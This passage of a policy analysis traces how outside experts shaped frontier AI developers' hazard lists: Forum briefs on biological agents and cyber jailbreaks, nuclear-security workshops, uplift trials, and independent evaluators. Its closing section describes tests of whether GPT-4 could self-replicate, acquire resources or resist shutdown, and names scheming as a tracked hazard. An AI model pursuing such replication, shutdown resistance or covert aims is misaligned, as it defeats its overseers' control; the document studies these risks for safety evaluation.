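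The Forum has since expanded its account of the biological threat. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which it published in July 2026, draws on experts from the Forum's members and from the wider AI safety and biosecurity fields. Biological tools are specialised AI systems, such as models that predict the effects of changes to a genome. The concern is that a general-purpose AI agent could choose and run such tools for someone who doesn't know how to use them. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND study which indicated that agents could already do some of this.

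The brief says agents could lower the barriers for non-experts, the familiar worry from 2025, and raise the ceiling of harm by helping sophisticated actors develop more advanced threats. It also connects loss of control to biology, because agents may do more of the work with little human involvement, making it harder for people to detect or interrupt. A test that measures only how well a chatbot answers questions would miss much of this, so the Forum recommends testing agents and tools together and watching what agents do across many steps instead of checking one reply at a time.

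This is an example of reshaping because a developer that followed the brief would still list "biological" in its framework, but would test different systems and worry about a wider range of attackers. The brief is preliminary and doesn't commit any member to a new threshold.

### Shared warnings and cyber thresholds

Members can also influence one another's lists privately. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats to the models, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The Forum's examples of such capabilities are CBRN threats, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy, the same three domains it called consensus in June.

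*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes the scope of the agreement as "deliberately narrow". The Forum argues that clear categories lead companies to share more and get usable information to the right technical teams. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, but that includes designing tests and informing their governance frameworks. If Anthropic found an unexpected dangerous capability, it could warn the other five members, and all six might revise their threat models within weeks without anyone outside knowing why. Anyone tracing influence would therefore do better to compare a member with a non-member, such as Cohere or xAI, than with another member.

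The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples. Withholding some details is sensible, since a description of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker. Antitrust and export-control rules are another obstacle to sharing, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what they allow companies to tell one another. So far only the six members take part, though the Forum hopes to include other developers and is exploring ways to share with governments.

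The Frontier Model Forum's first full technical report on a single hazard was *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February. The Forum attributes its findings to discussions among experts at member firms, so outsiders seem to have had a smaller role than in the biology brief, although the cyber workstream as a whole draws on academia and government. According to the report, members broadly agree on two thresholds. The first is again non-expert uplift, worded much as in the biology brief, and the second is a model's ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of unknown software flaws as an important warning sign.

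Google DeepMind defines its threshold in one sentence, as enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", while Microsoft has four levels. Of the members' thresholds in the report, only Meta's includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

The report is most useful where it criticises the Forum's own members. It notes that their frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. It also raises the question of whether developers should count the combined effect of many novices who each cause modest damage, or only the help that a model gives to one large attack. Counting only large attacks would leave out many small ones that together overwhelmed defenders. Acting on either point would change what members test for without adding a risk category.

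The Forum's latest product, a rating framework for cyber jailbreaks, applies the same approach to safeguards. The Forum had released it by 10 November 2026, when Ferreira (2026) covered it for Tom's Hardware in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* states that the framework is meant to let different organisations judge how serious a jailbreak is in the same way, so that they can compare findings and fix the most dangerous ones first. The public can comment until 21 December 2026. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and add the input it considers relevant. Commenters may well improve the ratings, but they cannot use this process to propose a new hazard.

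### Whose boundary it is

One could easily conclude that the six companies set the boundary around hazards they had already chosen. The Forum derived its consensus domains from its members' frameworks, explained their choices with four features, and then made those features the test for new hazards, so a hazard that resembles the existing ones will do well. The excluded harms also include several that could arise from ordinary, paid use of the members' products. The boundary matches the companies' interests, though there is no evidence that they designed the features to protect their sales. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a September 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, Tom Wheeler makes the general case against relying on the industry to oversee itself. The Forum partly agrees about the limits of its role, saying in the June report that deciding how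 much risk is acceptable requires public debate and appropriate governance as well as technical judgement.

The more favourable reading is that companies need common definitions before anyone can compare them. Without the biology brief, few readers would notice that OpenAI and Microsoft define an unskilled attacker differently. On this view, the boundary is also provisional. The Forum does not require a long record of harm, since it accepted autonomous behaviour as a domain despite the lack of historical precedent or an established way to assess it. Its funding has also occasionally gone beyond its core domains. The AI Safety Fund, which four members and several philanthropists set up, has paid for work on deceptive AI behaviour and synthetic content, as well as biosecurity projects such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

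The record since June 2025 supports the claim about comparison better than the claim about openness. The Forum has made progress in showing where its members' thresholds agree and differ, and its work on biological agents could change what they test. But it has not announced a fourth consensus domain. Its new nuclear workstream adds detail to a category that CBRN already included, and it has still not recognised harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind tracks, as a domain. Access is also uneven, because a virologist may be able to join a bimonthly meeting, while a labour economist who disagrees with where the boundary is drawn is offered an email address for feedback.

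The boundary may soon become harder to move. Meserole told Congress that work was under way to standardise frontier frameworks, and cited a project at INCITS, an American standards body, on managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. In September, the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that these three Forum members were separately exploring a self-regulatory organisation like the one that oversees American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Neither project has to adopt the Forum's four features, but if one did, a group that wanted developers to track a slower harm would have to change a formal standard as well as persuade six companies.

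## Nuclear security experts and the Forum's 2025 workshops

Developers listed nuclear weapons from the beginning, but only as part of a group. In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework tracked CBRN threats as one category, next to cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. In May 2025, Anthropic still had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. Within the group, biology got most of the attention. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) observed that AI developers had produced valuable advice on biological weapons but had discussed nuclear weapons less, perhaps because progress seemed to require nuclear expertise and access to secrets.

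Two companies gave nuclear risk lower priority in early 2025. On 11 February, Cohere (2025) published its framework, which excluded nuclear and radiological weapons. It concentrated on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as insecure code and discrimination in summaries of job applications. Cohere argued against tracking nuclear weapons because the research was immature. This argument was weak, since its only example was research on biology, which in its view had not properly compared language models with the internet. Cohere thanks researchers at two civil-society organisations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, for reviewing the framework, but it doesn't say what they advised and names no nuclear specialist.

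OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk to its Research Categories in April, but said it would still watch for models that could help someone create a radiological threat, or significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat or access to one, without detection. If a model could do this, the company said it would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly disliked some of the other changes, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he could "live with" this one because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats.

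### Who met and who paid

The Frontier Model Forum's meetings with nuclear experts began a few months later, so they cannot have prompted either decision. The Forum worked with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental organisation that Austria's foreign ministry and an American research centre set up in 2010. They held two virtual meetings, in July and October 2025, between people from the AI industry and international nuclear security experts, and consulted other specialists separately. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed on 2 December.

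The public knows the names of very few participants. VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025), an account of the December events, names the panel's speakers, who came from the Forum, the Austrian Institute of Technology, INTERPOL and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The events took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made the discussion franker, but outsiders cannot check which experts supported which conclusion, or whether the AI companies disagreed with them.

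The Forum paid for the workshops. Sarah Case Lackner, a fellow at VCDNP and former senior nuclear security officer at the IAEA, wrote the resulting report with Zaheed Kara. At the time of the December panel, Kara was the AI safety manager at the Forum, whose members the report's recommendations would affect. The report discloses the funding and describes the research as independent, but its biography of Kara mentions only that he has worked in the AI industry.

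The organisers considered only two harms that a malicious person or group might cause by misusing a general-purpose AI model, including one that works as an agent. The first was the theft of nuclear material of the kind most directly usable in an improvised weapon. The second was sabotage of a nuclear facility that released enough radiation to harm people outside its perimeter. They left out flaws in AI systems that nuclear plants themselves use and the theft of other radioactive materials, such as the sources used in hospitals and factories. The project therefore covered only part of CBRN's radiological category.

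### From weapon design to guarded material

OpenAI had downgraded nuclear risk largely because weapon design is secret. The workshops faced the same difficulty, so they studied an earlier step.

Lackner and Kara set out the reasoning. A modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any group that isn't a state, but a crude device might not be, and enough information to attempt one may already be public. Such a group lacks the nuclear material, most of which is kept in heavily guarded facilities. The first question for AI developers is therefore whether a model could help someone defeat the security around the material. People can study that without knowing how a bomb works, and the same question covers sabotage, which doesn't require a bomb.

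This would change what a developer tests. Suppose a company asks its model a hundred questions about weapon physics and the model answers them all badly. That result is reassuring under the older threat model, but it is weak evidence of safety under the new one, because the model might still be good at finding and combining public documents about a facility. A model that answered the physics questions well might also add little danger if its user couldn't get the material for a weapon.

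The participants thought the main danger was that AI could combine published information. Civil nuclear operators and regulators publish a great deal, partly so that the public can judge whether plants are safe. Few attackers could make sense of it all unaided, but a model might do it quickly. The participants expected AI to help attackers most while they were choosing a target and planning, and to speed up known kinds of attack more than create new ones.

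Some of the experts questioned how much of this was due to frontier AI, since older software can also sift through large amounts of data. This matters for developers' lists of tracked hazards because a slightly faster search through public records might not meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

Secrecy also remains a problem under the new threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a research update published in January 2026, says that focusing on the security of facilities and materials "effectively" avoids the problem of classified information. It later says that much of the critical information about security procedures and weaknesses at those facilities is itself sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI companies to design tests or set thresholds. The change of focus probably helps, because experts can discuss guards and fences in general terms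 more freely than weapon design. But a company would still need someone with access to a real plant's security information to check its model's conclusions about that plant.

The change also leaves part of the old hazard unexamined. A government that already has nuclear material doesn't need to steal any but might benefit from help designing a weapon. In March 2025, Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons. The workshops did not address that possibility.

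### Physical barriers and the case for acting at the plant

The experts had good reason to think that physical barriers limit what AI can add. Nuclear facilities use defence in depth, which means an attacker must get past several independent layers of physical and digital protection. They also give the most dangerous material the strongest protection. A model can supply information, but an attacker would probably still have to get into the highest-risk sites. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with biology and cybersecurity, which don't have the same built-in barriers.

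This argument is stronger when an AI model helps an attacker past one layer of security than when it helps at several. To use invented numbers, an attacker with a 10% chance of getting past each of four independent layers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past all four. A model that doubles the chance at one layer raises the total to only 2 in 10,000. If it doubles the chance at every layer, the total rises to 16 in 10,000, which is still small but 16 times the original risk. Good information about a whole facility could help an attacker at several layers at once. This is presumably why Lackner and Kara want operators to analyse safety, physical security and cybersecurity together, including failures that several systems share.

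They conclude that AI developers and the nuclear sector must share responsibility for reducing the risk, but that this responsibility will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear sector. One reason is that developers can't design safeguards for every facility in the world, especially when operators keep the details secret. Another is that some models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Some developers may also never add adequate safeguards. An operator therefore has to prepare for an attacker with an unrestricted model, regardless of how OpenAI or Google safeguards its own models.

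The Forum says that developers can identify some biological information that is dangerous in itself and train a model to withhold it, but that it is harder to find nuclear security information that is harmful apart from the infrastructure it describes. It therefore suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening facilities' protection than on testing AI models' capabilities.

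That conclusion suits the companies that funded the work, since nuclear operators and governments would pay for most of the remedy. The argument from open-weight models is still a good one for stronger protection at nuclear sites, but a much weaker one for testing AI models less. Lackner and Kara say that nuclear experts need to understand what current models can realistically do, and someone has to test the models to find out. They also ask developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive parts of facilities, and recommend regular, informal meetings between the nuclear and AI communities.

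Shifting responsibility for the remedy to the plants could also disadvantage the public. Countries could respond to a model that can combine public documents by publishing fewer of them, and Lackner and Kara say that countries may need to discuss how much information about nuclear facilities to release. People who live near a reactor might reasonably object to knowing less about its safety because of someone else's product. Speakers on the December panel raised a remedy that would put more of the burden back on AI developers, in which governments would use their funding to enforce rules on making AI systems traceable and explainable.

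The Forum's update is more tentative than the Vienna report. It calls its findings preliminary and leaves open which industry is best placed to act. Neither document proposes a threshold that a developer could copy into its framework. The Forum plans to develop shared threat models and tests that don't require classified information, but the public may not see all the results. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum will publish material from this work only after careful expert review, because even drawing attention to some threats could be dangerous.

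### Anthropic's work with the nuclear administration

Anthropic had meanwhile partnered with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The NNSA maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it already knew the secrets involved. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA specialists had been testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment since April 2024, several months before a US national security memorandum called for such classified tests. The specialists tried to get the models to reveal information that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic did not publish the findings, so outsiders don't know whether the models gave any dangerous help.

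In the second stage, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, secret knowledge influenced a product without leaving the government. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into the two groups.

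Privacy was a second obstacle, because Anthropic did not want to show its users' conversations to a national security agency. The company instead generated artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

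These results are encouraging but less conclusive than they look. Together, the three percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, where most conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, a 2% error rate could mean many false alarms. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system then identified them as harmless after reviewing groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running.

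The NNSA's contribution is much easier to trace than the workshops', because Anthropic names the agency and describes what it supplied. But the classifier is designed to flag conversations about developing weapons, the threat model that the Vienna participants had set aside. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that it was built to detect someone researching a power plant's security. Both groups of experts may be right, since a country could want to guard its weapon secrets as well as its reactors. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Forum so that other developers could copy it, but they are not obliged to.

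### What happened to the nuclear entries

Anthropic has since removed the nuclear threshold from its policy. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear or radiological ones. Anthropic most likely made the change in the complete rewrite of February 2026, because no later entry in the change log mentions it. The rewrite came a month after the Forum's update, and Anthropic, as a member, could have known the findings earlier. The timing is consistent with influence from the workshops, but Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which could explain the removal without the workshops.

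Nuclear risk still appears in the separate documents that the companies wrote for regulators. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported in December that Anthropic's plan for complying with California's law covered nuclear risks. OpenAI's May 2026 framework for California and the EU also lists them, and defines CBRN risk broadly enough to include stolen material. However, its explanation repeats the reasons from April 2025 almost word for word, including the secrecy of weapon design, and does not mention the theft of material or the sabotage of facilities. OpenAI also promises again to consult national security experts on how to assess the risk, but does not report what it has learned from them since it first made that promise.

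## Biosecurity experts and the biological threat model

Biologists began advising AI developers more than two years before the nuclear workshops. In early 2023, some were already testing whether Anthropic's models could help with biological weapons, and the company published its first framework that September. Biologists therefore had a chance to influence whether developers listed biology as a hazard and how they defined the threat.

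Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, did much of this early work. Its executive chair, Casagrande, described it to a US Senate forum in December 2023. According to his *Written Statement* (2023), Anthropic approached Gryphon, so Anthropic must already have suspected a problem. Gryphon's specialists wrote several dozen questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage of making and using a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a model's answers can vary. The models answered almost all of the questions accurately at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk.

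Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts over six months, which probably included Gryphon's work. The experts and the company began by defining the threat model together: which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how often the model would have to be right. A single alarming answer is weak evidence of danger, because an attacker often needs a long chain of accurate answers. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and the attacker can't spot the wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right in about 11% of attempts, compared with about 60% for a model that is right 95% of the time. This makes Gryphon's comparison with older models more worrying. Anthropic concluded that the danger was probably small but might become real within two to three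 years.

This is unusually direct evidence that outsiders shaped a threat model, although Anthropic had already chosen the subject. Gryphon had less visible success in broadening the threat model. It held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who identified other kinds of misuse, such as destroying an ecosystem, crippling the biotechnology economy or making life worse for an ethnic minority. Casagrande hoped the results would keep people from viewing AI safety "with a narrow lens". Anthropic wanted the results so it could train its models not to help with such plans, and it may have done so. But Anthropic's biological thresholds still cover only weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

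### The first uplift studies

Red-teaming could show that a model knew dangerous things, but not that it was more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Gryphon therefore worked with RAND, an American research institute, on an exercise in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. In December 2023 Casagrande reported early results in which teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better than teams without one, but not the science. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a RAND exercise, probably the finished version of the same study, that found no significant difference in how viable the plans were.

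In January 2024, OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and one of its virologists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

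With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, but each group had only about 25 people, too few to detect anything except a very large effect. The two groups are also hard to compare, because OpenAI had given the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The experts' seemingly larger gains are therefore not a clear reason to worry about skilled attackers first.

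OpenAI called the result at most a "mild uplift" and admitted that nobody knew how large an uplift would be meaningful. When it counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10, it found more with GPT-4 than without it on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. The study gave OpenAI no good reason to stop tracking biological risks, but it also didn't establish a clear level of uplift that should cause concern.

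### A virology test that most virologists fail

Trials with people are slow, and developers also wanted a test they could run on every new model. In April 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model released in November 2026, notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure the ability to carry out an attack.

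The questions are hard partly because a person or model must identify every true statement in a list of four to ten to get credit (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone guessing on a question with five statements would get it right about 3% of the time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues. They scored 21.1% on the questions without images.

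Models quickly overtook the experts. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay by an organiser of a later randomised controlled trial (RCT) in the laboratory, says that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that the company's Claude models had gone from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year. In November 2026, Beam's developers placed their model among the highest scorers, though they used only the 107 questions without images from what they described as a 279-question test. Once models outscore nearly all the experts, a higher score reveals little about whether the next model is more dangerous.

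### The trials behind Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's own trials had a more direct effect on a product. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes an early trial in which a model gave novices some uplift, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company ran another trial with Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other developers it examined, although OpenAI had run its own study 18 months earlier.

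People with Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic then put the model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections that Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says are intended to make a model harder to misuse or steal. The company called this a precaution because it had not shown that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic scientific education build a weapon, but could no longer confidently rule it out. A trial with ten people per group can be enough to undermine a claim that a model is safe, even though it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

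*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, largely supported the precaution but found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Epoch AI noted that existing tests arguably miss important physical obstacles, and thought that answering the sceptics would probably require studies of people doing physical work. Anthropic ran such a study in 2024, with only eight people and fairly basic tasks. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model.

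### Novices in a real laboratory

The much larger trial that followed was partly Anthropic's idea for settling the question, and the company co-sponsored it through the Frontier Model Forum. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Forum, the non-profit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the work.

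Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together imitate part of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

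Only 4 participants with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. Participants with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they generally got further through each task even when they did not finish it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with models became somewhat less confident in them over the weeks.

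The trial can't show that models were useless. Its designers chose the number of participants expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Even the upper end is well below the fivefold uplift considered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, where experts and forecasters associated an uplift of that size with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

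Novices working at a computer gained far more. Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts in three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Both studies used models from the same few months of 2025, so a developer could have called those models a large help to novices or a small one, depending on which kind of work it cared about. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) draws on about 15 years in and around biodefence to examine the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the actual danger.

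### Inexperience or bad advice

Sceptics usually attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a job and can't easily write down. If the need for this knowledge protects the public, scores on written tests overstate the risk, and better models might not change much. SecureBio has published two replies.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic laboratory skills, which they think people can learn in days to months, from expert judgement, which can take years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but consider inexperience with routine work a weak one, partly because so many students learn the basics. However, most of those students have teachers, unlike the attacker in this threat model. Active Site's results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves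 to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be difficult, but hardly anyone completed all the core tasks.

The second reply is stronger because it uses the trial's own records. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with RAND to examine participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the trial had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate from 21% to 41%. The models had often given bad advice on a step that people could do entirely at a computer, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of these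 mistakes.

The 41% probably overstates how well other novices would do, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis still makes the 2025 result much less reassuring about current models. Only another laboratory trial could show whether these models' better advice leads to more finished work.

### How the choice of attacker moves a threshold

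Anthropic handles these uncertainties with two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower one concerns known types of weapon and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic kept it in the July 2026 version of its policy, five months after the Active Site results showed no significant effect among novices. If Anthropic had required proof of success in a laboratory, Opus 4 would probably have stayed below the threshold.

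The higher threshold concerns new weapons and well-resourced teams. Some critics think developers should concentrate on this threshold. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site trial, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first.

By April 2026 Anthropic was testing skilled users as well. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary, describes a virology planning trial of the model of that name. Plans written with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for plans written with only the internet. At least a dozen experts also tried to get dangerous help from the model, and their median rating of its uplift was 2 out of 4. *RSP Evaluations*, another summary, explains this rating as saving meaningful time without consistently supplying new insights.

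Anthropic revised the higher threshold on 26 May 2026. The old wording in the table comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the April assessment, and the new wording from Anthropic's current policy.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | significantly help attackers make and use a weapon | replace scarce experts, of whom there may be only hundreds |
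| Example of an attacker | a moderately resourced team with expert backing | a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible harm | far beyond COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The revision made the threshold easier to reach by including weapons no worse than COVID-19, but harder to reach by helping experts. A model that saves a team of experts a few months of work apparently no longer meets the threshold unless it can also do work for which the team would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist.

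The difference soon mattered when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, the first Mythos model after the revision. It placed the model below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the old threshold described. The old threshold also required the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19, so Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed it, but Anthropic would have found it harder to explain why not. Anthropic also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below the revised threshold, "with some uncertainty".

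Anthropic (2026) explained the revision only as a way "to better track the threat model of concern". In April, the experts had distinguished between saving time and supplying rare insight, and the new wording relies on much the same distinction. Their findings may well have influenced it, but Anthropic credits nobody. The revision changed how the category is defined but left the list of tracked hazards the same.

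### The small circle of specialists

Very few organisations supply both the biological threat model and the evidence about it. Gryphon wrote questions and identified misuse scenarios for Anthropic's red-teaming, then wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks. SecureBio wrote the virology test, helped run the computer-based novice study that used it, assisted Active Site with its trial and later reanalysed the results. It has also built a test with the UK AI Security Institute, described in the institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). Staff from all six members of the Frontier Model Forum helped design or run Active Site's trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication.

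If biosecurity experts have overlooked a way to misuse biology, the tests they design probably won't cover it, and a developer could pass every test without learning of the danger. The experts may also have exaggerated a danger that brings them work. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI and others keep many of the test questions secret, for good reason.

The specialists' record is better than this suspicion suggests. RAND, OpenAI and Active Site all published results that failed to show significant uplift. Active Site registered its main analysis in advance, kept its sample assessors from knowing who had used a model, and gave its funders no authority over the design. Anthropic's case for relying on trusted partners is also reasonable, since the work requires rare expertise and the findings could help an attacker. The company concedes that written tests, which critics say overstate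 the risk, are "imperfect proxies" and that an AI-assisted attack is unlikely. It tracks biology anyway because an infectious agent could spread far beyond its first victims.

More independent checking would help, and some has begun. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, highlighted how much those conclusions depend on evaluations that people have to run. Such evaluations are hard to repeat for every model. The GovAI version of the organiser's essay, *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, recommends a new round of trials every six months and pilot studies of uplift to experts. It identifies a shortage of talented staff, especially people who can manage operations, rather than cost, as the main obstacle.

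## METR, Apollo Research and the risks of autonomous AI

Governments worried about pandemics and nuclear weapons long before chatbots existed. The fear that an AI system might copy itself, speed up its own development or deceive its developers came from a much smaller group of people. Some of them now work for independent evaluators, organisations that test other companies' AI models for dangers. Of all the outsiders, these evaluators have the best claim to have added to the hazards that developers track.

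METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. Apollo Research, founded in Britain that year, tests mainly for deception. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it intends each of its main lines of research to "feed directly into company risk management".

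Three hazards are closely associated with these evaluators: autonomous replication, the automation of AI research, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it. The table shows the date of the best-known early test for each hazard and when three developers added it to their frameworks.

| Hazard | Evaluator's test | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
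| Autonomous replication | ARC Evals, March 2023 | September 2023; only a checkpoint from October 2024 | May 2024; no separate entry from February 2025 | December 2023, within "model autonomy"; a Research Category from April 2025 |
| Automated AI research | METR, November 2024 | October 2024 | May 2024 | December 2023, within "model autonomy"; a category of its own from April 2025 |
| Scheming | Apollo, December 2024 | February 2026, as sabotage | February 2025 | April 2025, as Research Categories only |

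The dates support the evaluators' claim for replication, count against it for AI research, and leave it open for scheming.

### Autonomous replication

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC Evals access to early versions of the model. ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire resources, make copies of itself and resist shutdown. The team connected the model to software that let it run commands and plan over several steps, then gave it tasks that a self-copying system would need to complete. The team concluded from these preliminary experiments that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. It could not train the model further for the tasks and did not test the final version, so it may have underestimated what GPT-4 could do.

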